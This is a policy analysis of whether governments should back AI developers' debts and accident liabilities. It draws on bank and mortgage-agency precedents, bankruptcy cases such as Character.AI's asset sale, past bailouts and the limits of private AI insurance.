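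Investors assumed the government would cover the debts of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, though it had made no formal guarantee. Both companies had a line of credit with the Treasury and a public mission to support home ownership. The government had also helped troubled enterprises of this kind twice before, according to *The Rescue of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac* (Frame, Fuster and colleagues, 2015). The paper cites estimates that the two companies borrowed at rates 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points lower than their own finances justified.

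In *The GSE Implicit Subsidy and the Value of Government Ambiguity*, the Federal Reserve economist Passmore (2005) put the advantage at about 40 basis points, near the top of that range, by comparing yields on the companies' debt with yields on the debt of highly rated financial companies. On debt of $1.4 trillion, this was worth $5.6 billion a year. Passmore calculated that the future savings, together with some smaller benefits such as tax exemptions, had a present value of between $122 billion and $182 billion. Under his central assumptions, shareholders kept about half of this, while homeowners' mortgage rates fell by only about 7 basis points.

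Furman Center's *GSE Subsidy Abuse* describes how the two companies also used their cheap debt to buy large portfolios of mortgage bonds. Frame and colleagues report that the companies' shareholders' equity was consistently less than 4 per cent of their assets, so a small fall in asset values could wipe it out. Between 2003 and 2007, loans covering at least 90 per cent of a home's value rose from 7 to 16 per cent of Fannie Mae's newly purchased loans. That looks like moral hazard, though competition from private firms may also have pushed the company toward riskier loans.

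In a prospectus of 1 April 2008, Fannie Mae (2008) told investors that its certificates were "not guaranteed by the United States". Five months later, the government took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac through conservatorship. Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson stated that the Treasury's actions "have essentially guaranteed" the companies' securities, according to their regulator's *Mortgage Market Note 08-4* (FHFA, 2008). The Treasury eventually invested $187.5 billion in the two companies, and their existing shareholders lost nearly everything.

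Frame and colleagues judge that the rescue of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac stabilised the mortgage market, but the government has struggled to end it. *Why Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac for the First Time Aren't on Power Finance* (Coen, 2026) reports that both companies were still in conservatorship in April 2026, with no settled exit date. They support roughly 70 per cent of American home loans (KIOS, *Privatizing Fannie Mae is risky*, 2026), so a badly handled sale could raise mortgage rates across the country.

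Sacks's refusal resembles Snow's denial, and the investors who ignored Snow were right. But they had better evidence than an AI developer's lenders have today. OpenAI has no federal charter, Treasury credit line, or public mission from Congress. If a government granted a developer such privileges, lenders would have more reason to disbelieve a later promise to let it fail.

### Large banks before and after the Dodd-Frank reforms

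The large banks had no disclaimer as explicit as Fannie Mae's, but economists have studied their borrowing costs in more detail. In a 2014 paper, Acharya and colleagues compared the bond yields of the largest American financial companies with those of smaller ones, after accounting for differences in risk. They made the same comparison among companies outside finance, because a large company may borrow cheaply for reasons unrelated to a rescue, such as how easily investors can sell its bonds.

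By one estimate, expected government support saved the largest financial companies an average of about 30 basis points a year on borrowing between 1990 and 2012, and more than 100 in 2009. The subsidy was worth an estimated $30 billion a year on average, and more than $150 billion in 2009.

Congress tried to end these expectations with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The law prohibits rescues of individual failing financial companies and requires the largest banks to meet stricter capital standards. It also gives the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, a way to let a large bank's parent company fail while its subsidiaries keep operating. The agency can move the subsidiaries into a temporary new company, and the parent's shareholders and creditors take losses.

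Early evidence on the law was mixed. Acharya and colleagues found in 2014 that it had not significantly reduced expectations of support. The same year, *Large Bank Holding Companies*, a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, used 42 statistical models for each year from 2006 to 2013 to compare a bank with $1 trillion in assets to an otherwise similar one with $10 billion. In 2008 and 2009, all 42 models showed the larger bank borrowing more cheaply. By 2013, 30 of the 42 showed it paying more. But when the agency assumed that banks were as risky as during the crisis, its analysis suggested that the large banks' advantage might return.

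Acharya, Anginer and Warburton (2022) changed their conclusion in a later version of *The End of Market Discipline?*, which used more years of data. They found that the largest financial companies' bond yields had responded less to risk than those of smaller ones between 1990 and 2011, but found no significant difference from 2012 to 2020. Unlike in 2008, government support during the Covid-19 crisis in spring 2020 did not lower large companies' borrowing costs more than small companies'.

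*The Decline of Too Big to Fail* (Berndt, Duffie and Zhu, 2025) directly estimates the probability of a rescue by fitting a model of bank valuation to the accounts, share prices, share options and debt prices of six large American banks. Before the crisis, investors saw only about a 5 per cent chance that the government would let one of these banks' creditors suffer losses if it became insolvent, according to the American Economic Association's *Still too big to fail?* (2025). Afterward the figure rose to 10 per cent and eventually as high as 20 per cent. Investors still thought a rescue likely, with a probability of about 87 per cent on average.

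Berndt and colleagues found that the banks' borrowing costs rose by roughly 170 per cent after accounting for insolvency risk, even though investors still expected a rescue. The earlier example shows why a small change in expectations can have this effect. If the chance of rescue falls from 95 to 87 per cent, lenders expect to bear the loss in 13 defaults out of 100 instead of 5, so their expected loss rises by 160 per cent.

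In *Bailout Expectations, Default Risk and the Dynamics of Bank Credit Spreads*, Falasconi (2025) reached a similar answer by a third method. He used options that pay out when a bank's shares fall to estimate its chance of default, and compared this with the price of insuring the bank's debt. If the insurance becomes more expensive while default becomes less likely, creditors must expect to lose more in each default. He then used a model of the banking system to separate the causes, and attributed 28 basis points of a 34-point rise in large banks' borrowing costs after 2010 to lower expectations of a bailout.

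These studies disagree about how much of the implicit guarantee remains, but most of the later evidence points to a decline. They can't show what investors would expect in a new crisis. Berndt and colleagues used data that end in 2022, according to ANU College of Business and Economics' *CBE researchers publish in America's top economics journal*. The following year, Credit Suisse, one of the world's systemically important banks, collapsed, and the Swiss government helped arrange its sale to a rival.

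### Whether AI developers already have an implicit guarantee

The bank studies also provide the strongest reason to doubt that AI developers already have a guarantee. Acharya and colleagues found no comparable subsidy for large companies outside finance, so investors before 2012 apparently expected the government to save large banks but not large companies in general. We can therefore infer little from an AI developer's size about whether lenders expect a rescue.

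The limited market evidence on AI companies supports this. Insuring CoreWeave's debt costs 13 per cent a year. If investors expected to recover 40 per cent after a default and saw no chance of rescue, that price would imply a yearly default risk of about 22 per cent. If they saw an 80 per cent chance of rescue, no default risk below 100 per cent would explain the price. CoreWeave is not a developer, and lenders might treat OpenAI differently, but they are not relying on a rescue for every company in the AI boom.

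Falasconi's method could provide better evidence about developers, but it needs traded share options and debt insurance. A stock-market listing like the one Anthropic has filed for would be a first step. Until then, the claim that developers already have a valuable unpriced guarantee on their debt is a hypothesis. The case for an implicit guarantee is stronger for accident victims, whom a government would find hard to ignore, but bond prices don't measure the expectation that it would help them.

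### Whether a price and conditions would help

An explicit backstop has an advantage over an unspoken one because it lets the government require precautions while they could still prevent a disaster. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on AI insurance, argues that a government which commits in advance can ask for things such as security measures, disclosure or premiums in return. The government could also help insurers set prices by giving them summary scores from classified tests of AI models.

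If a government explicitly promises rescue so that it can charge for it, investors may come to expect rescue even more. In 1984 the US Comptroller of the Currency named eleven banks as too big to fail, and their shareholders gained, according to earlier research that Acharya and colleagues cite. In 2008 James Lockhart, the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, told senators that the companies' creditors had "an explicit guarantee". HousingWire's *Lockhart's Remarks Confuse GSE Debt, MBS Investors* reports that investors immediately accepted lower returns on the companies' debt, even though the government had already taken over both companies.

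Whether the explicit promise reduces the subsidy depends on how likely lenders already thought a rescue was. A full guarantee of the $100 billion debt in the earlier example would cost the government an expected $3 billion a year. Suppose it charges the developer half of that, $1.5 billion. If lenders had seen an 80 per cent chance of rescue, the yearly subsidy falls from $2.4 billion to $1.5 billion. If they had seen only a 10 per cent chance, it rises from $300 million to $1.5 billion. The fee must also rise with the developer's risk. Lenders who are unsure of a rescue still charge a riskier developer somewhat more, and a full guarantee with a flat fee would remove that penalty.

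Trout acknowledges that governments price such risks badly. The federal flood insurance programme has had persistent trouble with its premiums, and the federal schemes for terrorism and nuclear accidents have charged essentially flat rates. He still credits the terrorism and nuclear schemes with getting private companies to take on more insurance, because insurers and their customers knew where their own responsibility ended. Trout is working on a way to charge developers according to their estimated risk. He warns on his MATS research fellowship page, *Cristian Trout*, that a badly designed backstop "will simply be a subsidy for AI companies".

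Suppose a government promises to cover an AI developer's accidents only if the developer follows certain safety rules, and the developer breaks them and causes a disaster. If the government couldn't have refused to help the victims before it made the promise, it can't refuse now, so its threat to withhold payment is no more believable than its original threat to do nothing. Good pricing wouldn't fix this. The government would have to enforce the rules before any accident, through inspections, higher fees and fines, or recover the money from the developer afterward. It could also impose inspections and safety rules without offering a backstop.

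Instead of pricing the guarantee to lenders, a government can make refusing a rescue less damaging. The Dodd-Frank reforms attempted this for banks. An AI developer could prepare for failure similarly, by setting money aside to keep its models available while essential users switch to another supplier. A government that knew those users were safe would find it much easier to let the lenders lose their money.

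## Loans, guarantees and rescues

A government can back a company's debts before anything goes wrong, through a loan guarantee, or afterwards, through a rescue. It can set the price and conditions of a guarantee in advance, but officials usually improvise the terms of a rescue within days, when the company knows how badly they want to prevent its collapse.

### How a federal loan guarantee works

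The United States already guarantees loans for energy projects, ships and farms. A guarantee for data-centre chips, which Sarah Friar briefly suggested, would probably work in much the same way:

1. Congress creates a programme and decides what it may support.
2. A company applies. The agency in charge estimates how likely the company is to default and how much the project's assets would then sell for.
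3. Congress sets aside money for the expected loss, or the company pays it as a fee.
4. A lender makes the loan, and the agency promises to repay it if the company doesn't.
5. If the company defaults, the agency pays the lender, takes over its claim and tries to recover the money.

Suppose a company is building a data centre for $12.5 billion and wants to borrow $10 billion and repay it in one payment after five years. The company will pay interest throughout, but has a 20 per cent chance of being unable to repay the $10 billion. If it defaults, the building and its ageing chips would sell for $4 billion, leaving the lender $6 billion short.

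Without a guarantee, the lender's expected loss is 20 per cent of $6 billion, or $1.2 billion. If Treasury bonds pay 4 per cent, the lender must charge about 6.2 per cent to match that return on average. It will want more than that for taking the risk, especially because data-centre borrowers are most likely to default when the lender's other investments are also doing badly. If it asks for 8 per cent, the borrower pays $800 million a year in interest. With a full guarantee, the lender might accept 4.5 per cent, or $450 million, saving the borrower $350 million a year.

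The guarantee also raises the share of the project that debt can finance. A cautious lender might refuse to lend $10 billion against assets that could end up worth $4 billion, and offer $6 billion instead. The owners would then have to find $6.5 billion themselves. With a full guarantee, the lender has little reason to worry about the resale value, so the government has to limit the loan. The Energy Department's main programme can guarantee debt of up to 80 per cent of a project's cost, or $10 billion in this case.

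If the company defaults after five years, the losses fall as follows:

| Arrangement | Owners lose | Lender loses | Government loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 billion loan, no guarantee | $6.5 billion | $2 billion | nothing |
| $10 billion loan, no guarantee | $2.5 billion | $6 billion | nothing |
| $10 billion loan, full guarantee | $2.5 billion | nothing | $6 billion |
| $10 billion loan, government covers 80 per cent of the lender's loss | $2.5 billion | $1.2 billion | $4.8 billion |

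The total is $8.5 billion in every row. But a full guarantee makes it more likely that someone builds a bad project, because the lender has no reason to turn it down. A lender that could still lose $1.2 billion will check the plans more carefully.

The Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990 determines how a loan guarantee appears in the budget. The agency estimates the guarantee's lifetime cost, converts it into today's money using Treasury interest rates, and records it when the lender pays out the loan. If the agency expects a loss of $1.2 billion in five years, the budget shows a cost of about $990 million, or no cost if the borrower pays a fee of that size.

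This estimate could easily be wrong for AI, because nobody has decades of experience with the resale value of data centres full of chips. If the chance of default were 40 per cent and the assets would fetch only $2 billion, the guarantee would cost $2.6 billion. The agency must revise its estimate every year, and any extra money comes automatically, without a vote in Congress.

The official method also puts no price on risk itself. In the example, private lenders wanted an extra $350 million a year to lend without the guarantee, and those payments have a present value of roughly $1.5 billion. A borrower who paid the full $990 million fee would still receive a subsidy of more than $500 million. The Congressional Budget Office publishes "fair-value" estimates that include the market price of risk, but the budget generally doesn't use them.

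Even a well-priced guarantee gives taxpayers a share of the losses and none of the profits. The solar manufacturer Solyndra went bankrupt in 2011 after borrowing more than $500 million with an Energy Department guarantee, and the government recovered very little. Tesla borrowed $465 million from the same department and repaid it with interest nine years early, but taxpayers gained nothing from the large rise in Tesla's shares. A government can avoid this by asking for shares, or options to buy them, in return for its support.

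### The support AI companies already receive

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues in *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* that the US government has already started bailing out AI companies. It defines a bailout as support to prevent a collapse, yet most of the companies it lists were growing fast. Whether or not the support is a bailout, it is a backstop only if the government owes or loses more when a company fails.

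- Tax breaks: About forty states subsidise data centres, according to Ramzanali (2026), in *After the AI Crash*, a set of proposals for Congress. In Missouri, a project that creates ten jobs and invests $25 million pays no state or local sales tax. Like the tax credits OpenAI sought, these breaks are subsidies but not backstops.
- Energy loans: The federal government backed a $1 billion loan to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, which will supply Microsoft's data centres. This is a credit backstop, but for the power company that owns the reactor. Microsoft benefits only indirectly.
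- Procurement: When an agency pays for an AI service, it is an ordinary customer. It becomes more like a guarantor if it promises to buy a data centre's output for ten years whether or not it needs it, because banks can then lend against the promise.
- Permitting and federal land: Faster approval and cheap sites reduce the cost of building. They leave the losses from a failed project with its owners and lenders.

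Government support for AI developers could soon include real backstops. A July 2025 executive order encourages federal agencies to offer data-centre projects loans, loan guarantees and agreements to buy their output. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for "tax credits, loans, and other vehicles" to support AI infrastructure, according to *Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests* (2026), published by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office.

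Some financiers' forecasts include a possible role for public money. Ramzanali describes a J.P. Morgan analysis that expects $5 trillion of investment in AI infrastructure over five years. The bank's analysts estimated how much each private source could provide and found a $1.4 trillion gap, which they said alternative capital or government would need to fill.

In an interview with Hendrix in *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts* (2026), Ramzanali worried less about a cheque to a failing company, which would be unpopular, than about a "slow bailout" through tax breaks and overpriced government contracts. These measures are better described as subsidies, because taxpayers pay for them even if the AI boom never ends, and lenders can't count on them for repayment if it does.

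### Whether the new permitting law is a hidden rescue

After the savings-and-loan crisis of the 1980s, the law professor Cheryl Block distinguished between overt and covert bailouts in *Overt and Covert Bailouts* (1992), and critics now apply her terms to AI. An overt bailout gives a company cash or guarantees its debts. A covert bailout supports a struggling business through measures that disguise the purpose and the beneficiary, such as tax relief, looser rules or protection from competition. *Businesses still benefitting from hidden federal bailouts*, from Washington University in St. Louis, lists Block's examples from the 2008 crisis, including new tax credits and lenient rulings by the tax authorities.

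In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer applied the idea to the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act while the House was considering it. The Senate had passed the bill in November 2026 by 62 votes to 33, and the House passed it on 1 December by 249 to 176, with 46 Democrats in favour, according to Townhall's *'Huge Legacy Piece for Trump'* (2026). President Trump signed it on 3 December, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026).

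The law speeds up federal approval of pipelines, power plants, wind farms and data centres. Agencies generally have 120 days to decide after an environmental review, opponents have 150 days to bring certain lawsuits, and agencies can rarely revoke a permit once it is in force, according to Contractor's *House Passes Bipartisan Permitting Reform Bill*.

Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer's most specific objection concerns electricity. A utility may have to build power lines and substations for a new data centre, but the bill doesn't require the data centre to pay for them in advance. The utility needs only "reasonable financial assurances" that it can recover the cost from the data centre's owner or operator, which is often a shell company with few assets. If the AI boom collapses, as the telecoms boom did in the early 2000s, households could have to pay for equipment that nobody needs.

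Suppose a utility spends $1 billion on equipment for a data centre owned by a shell company, which provides a $200 million deposit. The shell company pays another $100 million and then goes bankrupt. The utility keeps the deposit and tries to recover the remaining $700 million from its other customers. If the shell company's wealthy parent had guaranteed the bill, the parent would owe the $700 million.

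Supporters reply that the law makes data centres pay more. The leaders of the New Democrat Coalition, a group of centrist House Democrats, said Congress was imposing "the toughest restrictions on data centers" by charging them for their power and for grid upgrades. WBJB's *House sends sweeping permitting bill that's split environmentalists to Trump's desk* (2026) reports that supporters and critics both want to shift more transmission costs to data centres. An executive at the Natural Resources Defense Council, which opposed the bill, objected mainly because it weakens environmental laws.

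The law is not a bailout in Block's sense. AI companies lobbied for it and will gain from it, but many wind farms and gas plants will gain too, and a faster permit is little help to a company that can't pay its lenders. Only the electricity provision could move losses from a failed data centre to the public, and whether it does depends on what regulators accept as reasonable assurance. If they insist on large deposits or guarantees from parent companies, households could be better protected than before.

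### What happens when a developer goes bankrupt

An American developer that ran out of money would probably file for bankruptcy under Chapter 11, which allows a company to keep operating under a court's supervision. Under Chapter 7, a trustee normally closes the company and sells what it owns. The filing stops most creditors from suing the company or seizing its property. The company can cancel contracts, such as orders for computing that it can't afford, and the supplier then claims its losses alongside the other creditors. Anyone who lends new money to keep the company running is usually repaid before the old lenders.

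The company can then restructure its debts or sell the business. Section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code lets a buyer take the valuable parts without most of the old debts, and the creditors share the proceeds.

Character.AI, a chatbot company once worth more than $1 billion, is using this procedure. It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and asked the court to let it sell its assets free of creditors' claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month and faced lawsuits alleging that its chatbots had pushed children to harm themselves.

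In early December a new company, Smirks and Pangs, won the auction for Character.ai's app and business with $24.7 million in cash, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. Other parts of the bid brought its total value to $32 million. Disney agreed to pay another $20 million for a licence to some of the technology. A judge still has to approve both deals at a hearing set for 7 and 8 December.

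If the judge approves the two sales, users will keep their service while shareholders and creditors take losses. The sales would bring in $44.7 million in cash. Character.AI estimated its debts at $50 million to $100 million, so people with injury claims may not be paid in full.

A large developer would be harder to keep running, though perhaps not as hard as the size of its commitments suggests. Anthropic's figures for early 2026 suggest that customers' payments might easily cover the cost of running existing models once a bankrupt developer had stopped training new ones and cancelled many of its computing contracts. But the developer would need cash in the first few weeks, and its cloud suppliers would expect payment for any computing they provided after the bankruptcy filing. If a wider panic had frightened away private lenders, the government might be the only willing lender.

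#### Selling the weights

A developer's most valuable assets include its model weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how a model behaves. New Consensus' *The Won't Get Fooled Again Act*, a proposal for taking over failed banks and AI companies, warns that a Chinese company could buy a model in a bankruptcy sale for a tiny fraction of its development cost. Weights are computer files that a buyer can copy, so a government that later regretted the sale couldn't be sure of getting every copy back.

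The government can already prevent many such sales. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses, and the president can block a purchase on national security grounds. But a foreign company that bought only a licence to use the weights, without acquiring a business, might escape this review. Export controls could stop that deal only if they covered the model. The Biden administration introduced controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models in January 2025, and the Trump administration announced four months later that it was scrapping them. An American buyer with poor security could also lose the weights to thieves, and bankruptcy law doesn't require a buyer to show that it can protect them.

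When a bankrupt AI developer is sold, the court may not know at first who is buying. The contract for the sale of Character.AI covers the company's models and their parameters, according to Exame's *Character.AI tem leilão marcado e oferta inclui chats* (2026). State attorneys general complained that the contract named no parent company or investors and would have let foreign investors reveal their identities only to Character.AI, according to IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm*. The Justice Department office that supervises bankruptcies objected to the secrecy, but withdrew its objection after learning that a fund called Octave was paying. Character.AI's models are not especially dangerous, but if a model could help its owner attack computer networks, officials would need to approve possible buyers before the auction began.

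#### Selling user data

Users' conversations can be valuable too. If selling personal information would break a bankrupt company's privacy policy, the court generally has to appoint an independent ombudsman to examine the sale. The court in the Character.AI case appointed one. Attorneys general from 42 states objected to the company's plan because it covered chats from more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million that belonged to minors.

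Character.AI now says in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the buyer will not receive any accounts or data of users under 18. The buyer will receive adults' chats so that those users can keep using the service. When 23andMe's customer DNA data was sold in 2025, the buyer similarly agreed to new limits on its use, according to Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Co-Founder, Former CEO Wins Auction for Genetic Data* (2025). The final terms of the Character.AI sale were better for children than the original plan, but only after dozens of states had gone to court.

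### What AIG and the carmakers paid for their rescues

The rescues of the insurer AIG and of the carmakers General Motors and Chrysler show how different the terms of a bailout can be.

| | AIG | General Motors and Chrysler |
|---|---|---|
| Size | $85 billion loan at first, with total commitments later reaching about $182 billion | $17.4 billion in loans at first, and about $80 billion in total, including aid to the industry's finance companies |
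| Price | Initial interest 8.5 percentage points above the rate banks charged each other, plus fees | Initial interest 3 points above that rate |
| Ownership | The government took 79.9 per cent, and later held 92 per cent | The government took 61 per cent of the new General Motors and about 10 per cent of the new Chrysler |
| Management | The government replaced the chief executive | The government forced out General Motors' chief executive, and Fiat took over the management of Chrysler |
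| Final result | Public gain of $22.7 billion | Public loss of about $9 billion |

The AIG rescue looks better for taxpayers than the rescue of General Motors and Chrysler, but it was also better for creditors. AIG avoided bankruptcy, and the rescue paid banks such as Goldman Sachs in full for securities that AIG had insured. AIG's shareholders also kept a small stake. General Motors and Chrysler went through bankruptcy. General Motors' old shareholders lost everything, and its bondholders exchanged about $27 billion of debt for a tenth of the new company and options to buy more. The carmakers' rescue therefore gave lenders more reason to be careful, even though it cost the public money.

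The official results also leave out some of the help. The tax authorities let AIG and General Motors keep using past losses to reduce their future taxes, although a large change of ownership would normally have restricted this. This relief, given on top of an open rescue, fits Block's description of a covert bailout, and *Measuring the True Cost of Government Bailout* (Block, 2010) called for the federal budget to count such indirect support. The reported profit on AIG also leaves out the risk to taxpayers, since the government could have lost tens of billions of dollars if markets had not recovered.

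*A Framework for Bailout Regulation* (Casey and Posner, 2015) concludes that the government's rescues of 2008 and 2009 helped end the crisis but were ad hoc and politicised. If an AI developer ever needs public money, the General Motors rescue is a better model than the AIG rescue. The government lent General Motors enough to keep operating in bankruptcy when private lenders would not, and a new company bought the useful parts of the business within about six weeks. An AI developer could serve its customers during a similar process while its shareholders and lenders took losses. The main argument for paying AIG's trading partners was that they could have panicked if AIG had filed for bankruptcy.

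### Plans for avoiding a rescue

The simplest alternative is to refuse support. In October 2026 two senior House Democrats, Greg Casar and Maxine Waters, drafted a resolution saying that Congress "must refuse to provide any additional funds or exceptional regulatory support" to companies facing collapse because of AI. It calls instead for helping the Americans harmed. Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'* reports that the resolution would not be binding, that its sponsors had not introduced it as of 28 October, and that Casar wanted a vote early in the next Congress.

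The resolution mentions regulatory support, so it would oppose some covert bailouts as well as overt ones. It also covers banks and other financial institutions that get into trouble through AI, and a promise not to rescue those would be the hardest to keep. Block has said that "no more bailout" promises are not credible even when Congress writes them into law (Martin, 2012, *Financial regulatory systems fragmented and unprepared for next crisis, says bailout expert*). In 2023 the government protected every depositor at Silicon Valley Bank, which was not on the list of systemically important institutions. A non-binding resolution would mainly make it more embarrassing for members of Congress to vote for a bailout later.

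Ramzanali also opposes bailing out AI companies, but wants Congress to insist on public benefits, such as shares, if it gives any company relief. Most of *After the AI Crash* covers other measures the government should take. Ramzanali wants it to extend unemployment support for workers, and to buy bankrupt data centres cheaply and turn them into a public cloud for researchers. The national laboratories, which already run large computers, could operate the cloud.

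Buying a data centre at auction isn't a bailout if the government pays no more than other bidders would, because the lenders still lose the difference between the price and their loan. Ramzanali warns that public bidders could push prices up, and lenders who expected this would have a weak form of guarantee. The government would also have to be selective, because chips lose value quickly and a half-built data centre without a power connection may be worth very little.

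New Consensus would go further and turn a failed developer into a public utility. A new federal agency would take over a systemically important AI company, dismiss its managers, keep its services running and eventually convert it into a public research institution. Shareholders would get nothing. A tax on computing would pay for the plan, and the agency would value the company by its equipment and proven technology instead of its former share price.

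This would solve several problems that bankruptcy handles badly. The agency would put keeping the models running ahead of repaying creditors, and no foreign company could buy the weights. But the claim that it would cost the public nothing is too optimistic. A tax that raised $5 billion a year would have collected only $10 billion if a large developer failed after two years. That might be enough to keep existing models running for a long time, but not to build new ones that could compete with private rivals, and many of the best researchers would probably leave. The agency could also override a company's policy of deleting data when it fails. That would preserve useful models, but it could preserve a dangerous model that its developer had good reason to destroy.

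A developer could instead write a plan for its own failure while it is still healthy. Large American banks already have to produce such plans, often called living wills. An AI developer's plan might:

- identify the hospitals, utilities and other essential users that depend on each model, and how long each would need to switch;
- keep secure copies of the weights and software where a court-appointed manager could use them;
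- include agreements with cloud companies to go on providing computing during a bankruptcy;
- list buyers that have passed security checks, and say which data and models nobody may buy.

The plan would also need money. At Anthropic's rate of spending in early 2026, serving every customer for six months would cost $2.4 billion if none of them paid. A smaller reserve could cover only essential users. The developer would have to put the reserve in a trust that its creditors couldn't touch, or they might claim it when users needed it. The government could also promise to lend to the bankrupt company if private lenders refused, on conditions published in advance. Block has suggested defining beforehand when the government will intervene, according to *Better regulatory infrastructure and clear federal budgeting rules are necessary*, from Washington University in St. Louis.

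Officials may still abandon a plan for handling a company's failure when they need it. Swiss regulators had one for Credit Suisse, but in 2023 the authorities arranged the bank's sale instead because they feared that following the plan would spread panic. An AI developer has no depositors to panic, so its plan would be easier to follow. The plan would be most likely to fail if several developers collapsed together, since each might be counting on the same cloud companies and few buyers.

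## Why private insurance runs out

A plan that keeps a failed developer's models running does not compensate the people those models have already harmed. Without public help, they can collect only from the developer's assets and its insurers, and after a catastrophe both could fall far short of the losses.

### What makes a risk insurable

Insurers often judge a new kind of risk by nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published in 1982. Five concern the losses: whether they occur at random, how often they occur, how large they are on average, how large the worst could be, and whether customers know much more about the risk than the insurer does. Two concern the market: whether customers will pay an adequate premium and whether insurers will offer enough cover. The last two are whether the law and public policy allow the insurance.

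The Geneva Association (2025), an insurance industry think tank, applied these criteria to generative AI, which produces text, images and code. In its summary, the association highlights three problems: the worst possible loss, the average loss, and how little insurers know about the systems their customers use. The association calls its ratings subjective. They cover everyday failures, such as false statements and copyright claims, and catastrophic risks would rate worse on most of the criteria.

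### Claims that arrive together

Suppose 1,000 companies each buy $10 million of cover, and each has a 1 per cent chance of losing the full amount in a given year. On average ten will claim, at a total cost of $100 million. If their accidents are unrelated, the number of claims will rarely be far from ten. Trout notes that European rules require an insurer to hold enough money to survive a year with 99.5 per cent confidence. Here that means $190 million, enough for 19 claims. If investors want to earn 10 per cent a year on the capital they put at risk, each company will pay a premium of about $108,000.

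Now suppose all 1,000 companies use the same AI model, and the 1 per cent is the chance that a defect in the model harms all of them at once. The average cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer must be able to pay $10 billion in the bad year. Each company's premium rises to about $1 million, ten times its expected loss. Insurers who call a risk uninsurable often mean that hardly anyone would pay the premium.

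Actual AI losses would fall between these two cases, because companies use the same model for different tasks and with different safeguards. But three providers account for more than 80 per cent of business deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. According to aicentral's *The coverage gap*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not thousands of simultaneous claims caused by one provider's mistake.

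### Thin data, changing systems and limited capital

To set a premium, an insurer needs some idea of what a typical claim will cost. Losses from generative AI vary enormously. Air Canada lost C$812 when its chatbot gave a customer false information, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. Both figures come from *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. Neither case helps much in estimating the cost of an AI-driven attack on a power grid.

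Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, argues that the speed of AI's change is a bigger problem for insurers than missing data, because actuaries assume that past losses predict future ones. He considers missing data less serious because every new risk lacks a history and insurers can test AI systems cheaply. He points out that nuclear insurers, with very little data, estimated the frequency of serious accidents far better than a government report did.

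The length of the tasks that AI agents can complete is doubling roughly every four months, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. At that rate, an insurer that sells a one-year policy will, by the time it expires, be covering agents that can handle tasks about eight times as long. Testing helps only if the insurer has access to the model. CSIS cites an analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which found that insurers can't properly evaluate the most capable models because developers restrict who may use them.

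The last constraint is capital. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* judges that losses in the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurers but not exceed what they could pay, and treats larger losses as uninsurable. Insurers do have more money than that, and have paid over $100 billion for natural disasters in several recent years, but they collect premiums for those disasters worldwide and have decades of records. They may pay once for an unfamiliar risk and then stop selling the cover. Trout recalls that insurers quickly limited terrorism cover or stopped offering it after the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost them $32.5 billion.

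### The market in 2026

Aon estimates that more than 90 per cent of insured AI risk is "silent", according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Silent risk arises under ordinary policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it, so an insurer may have to cover an AI accident even though it didn't include that risk in the price.

Insurers have begun to limit this exposure. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* reports that by November 2025, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from corporate policies. Berkley's wording was the broadest, covering "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Read literally, it would let the insurer refuse a claim because the person suing had mentioned AI, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion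 yet.

In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, made generative AI exclusions for general liability insurance available to the whole industry. Most businesses buy this insurance to cover injuries, property damage and harms such as defamation. Insurance Journal (2026) describes three of the forms. One removes all cover for losses arising from generative AI, another removes only the cover for defamation and similar harms, and a third removes cover for injuries and damage caused by a company's products or finished work. Verisk is considering further exclusions for AI agents.

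Counts of AI exclusions can overstate how widely insurers use them. Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports 4,078 exclusion records up to 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. The count comes from a company that sells insurance, and because it goes state by state, one insurer's form can appear dozens of times. An insurer is allowed to attach a form in force to its policies, but may not have done so. In *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*, published in November, the law firm Hunton still described the rollout of AI exclusions as limited. Customers are resisting too. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers in October that it would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposed AI exclusions.

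Some insurers do sell cover specifically for AI, but in small amounts. Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, Trout's employer, has the same limit, and Armilla, another specialist, offers up to $25 million. OpenAI has reportedly arranged about $300 million of cover for new AI risks, which would pay 0.3 per cent of the damages from a $100 billion accident. The head of Testudo, a British AI insurer, says that the largest developers would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

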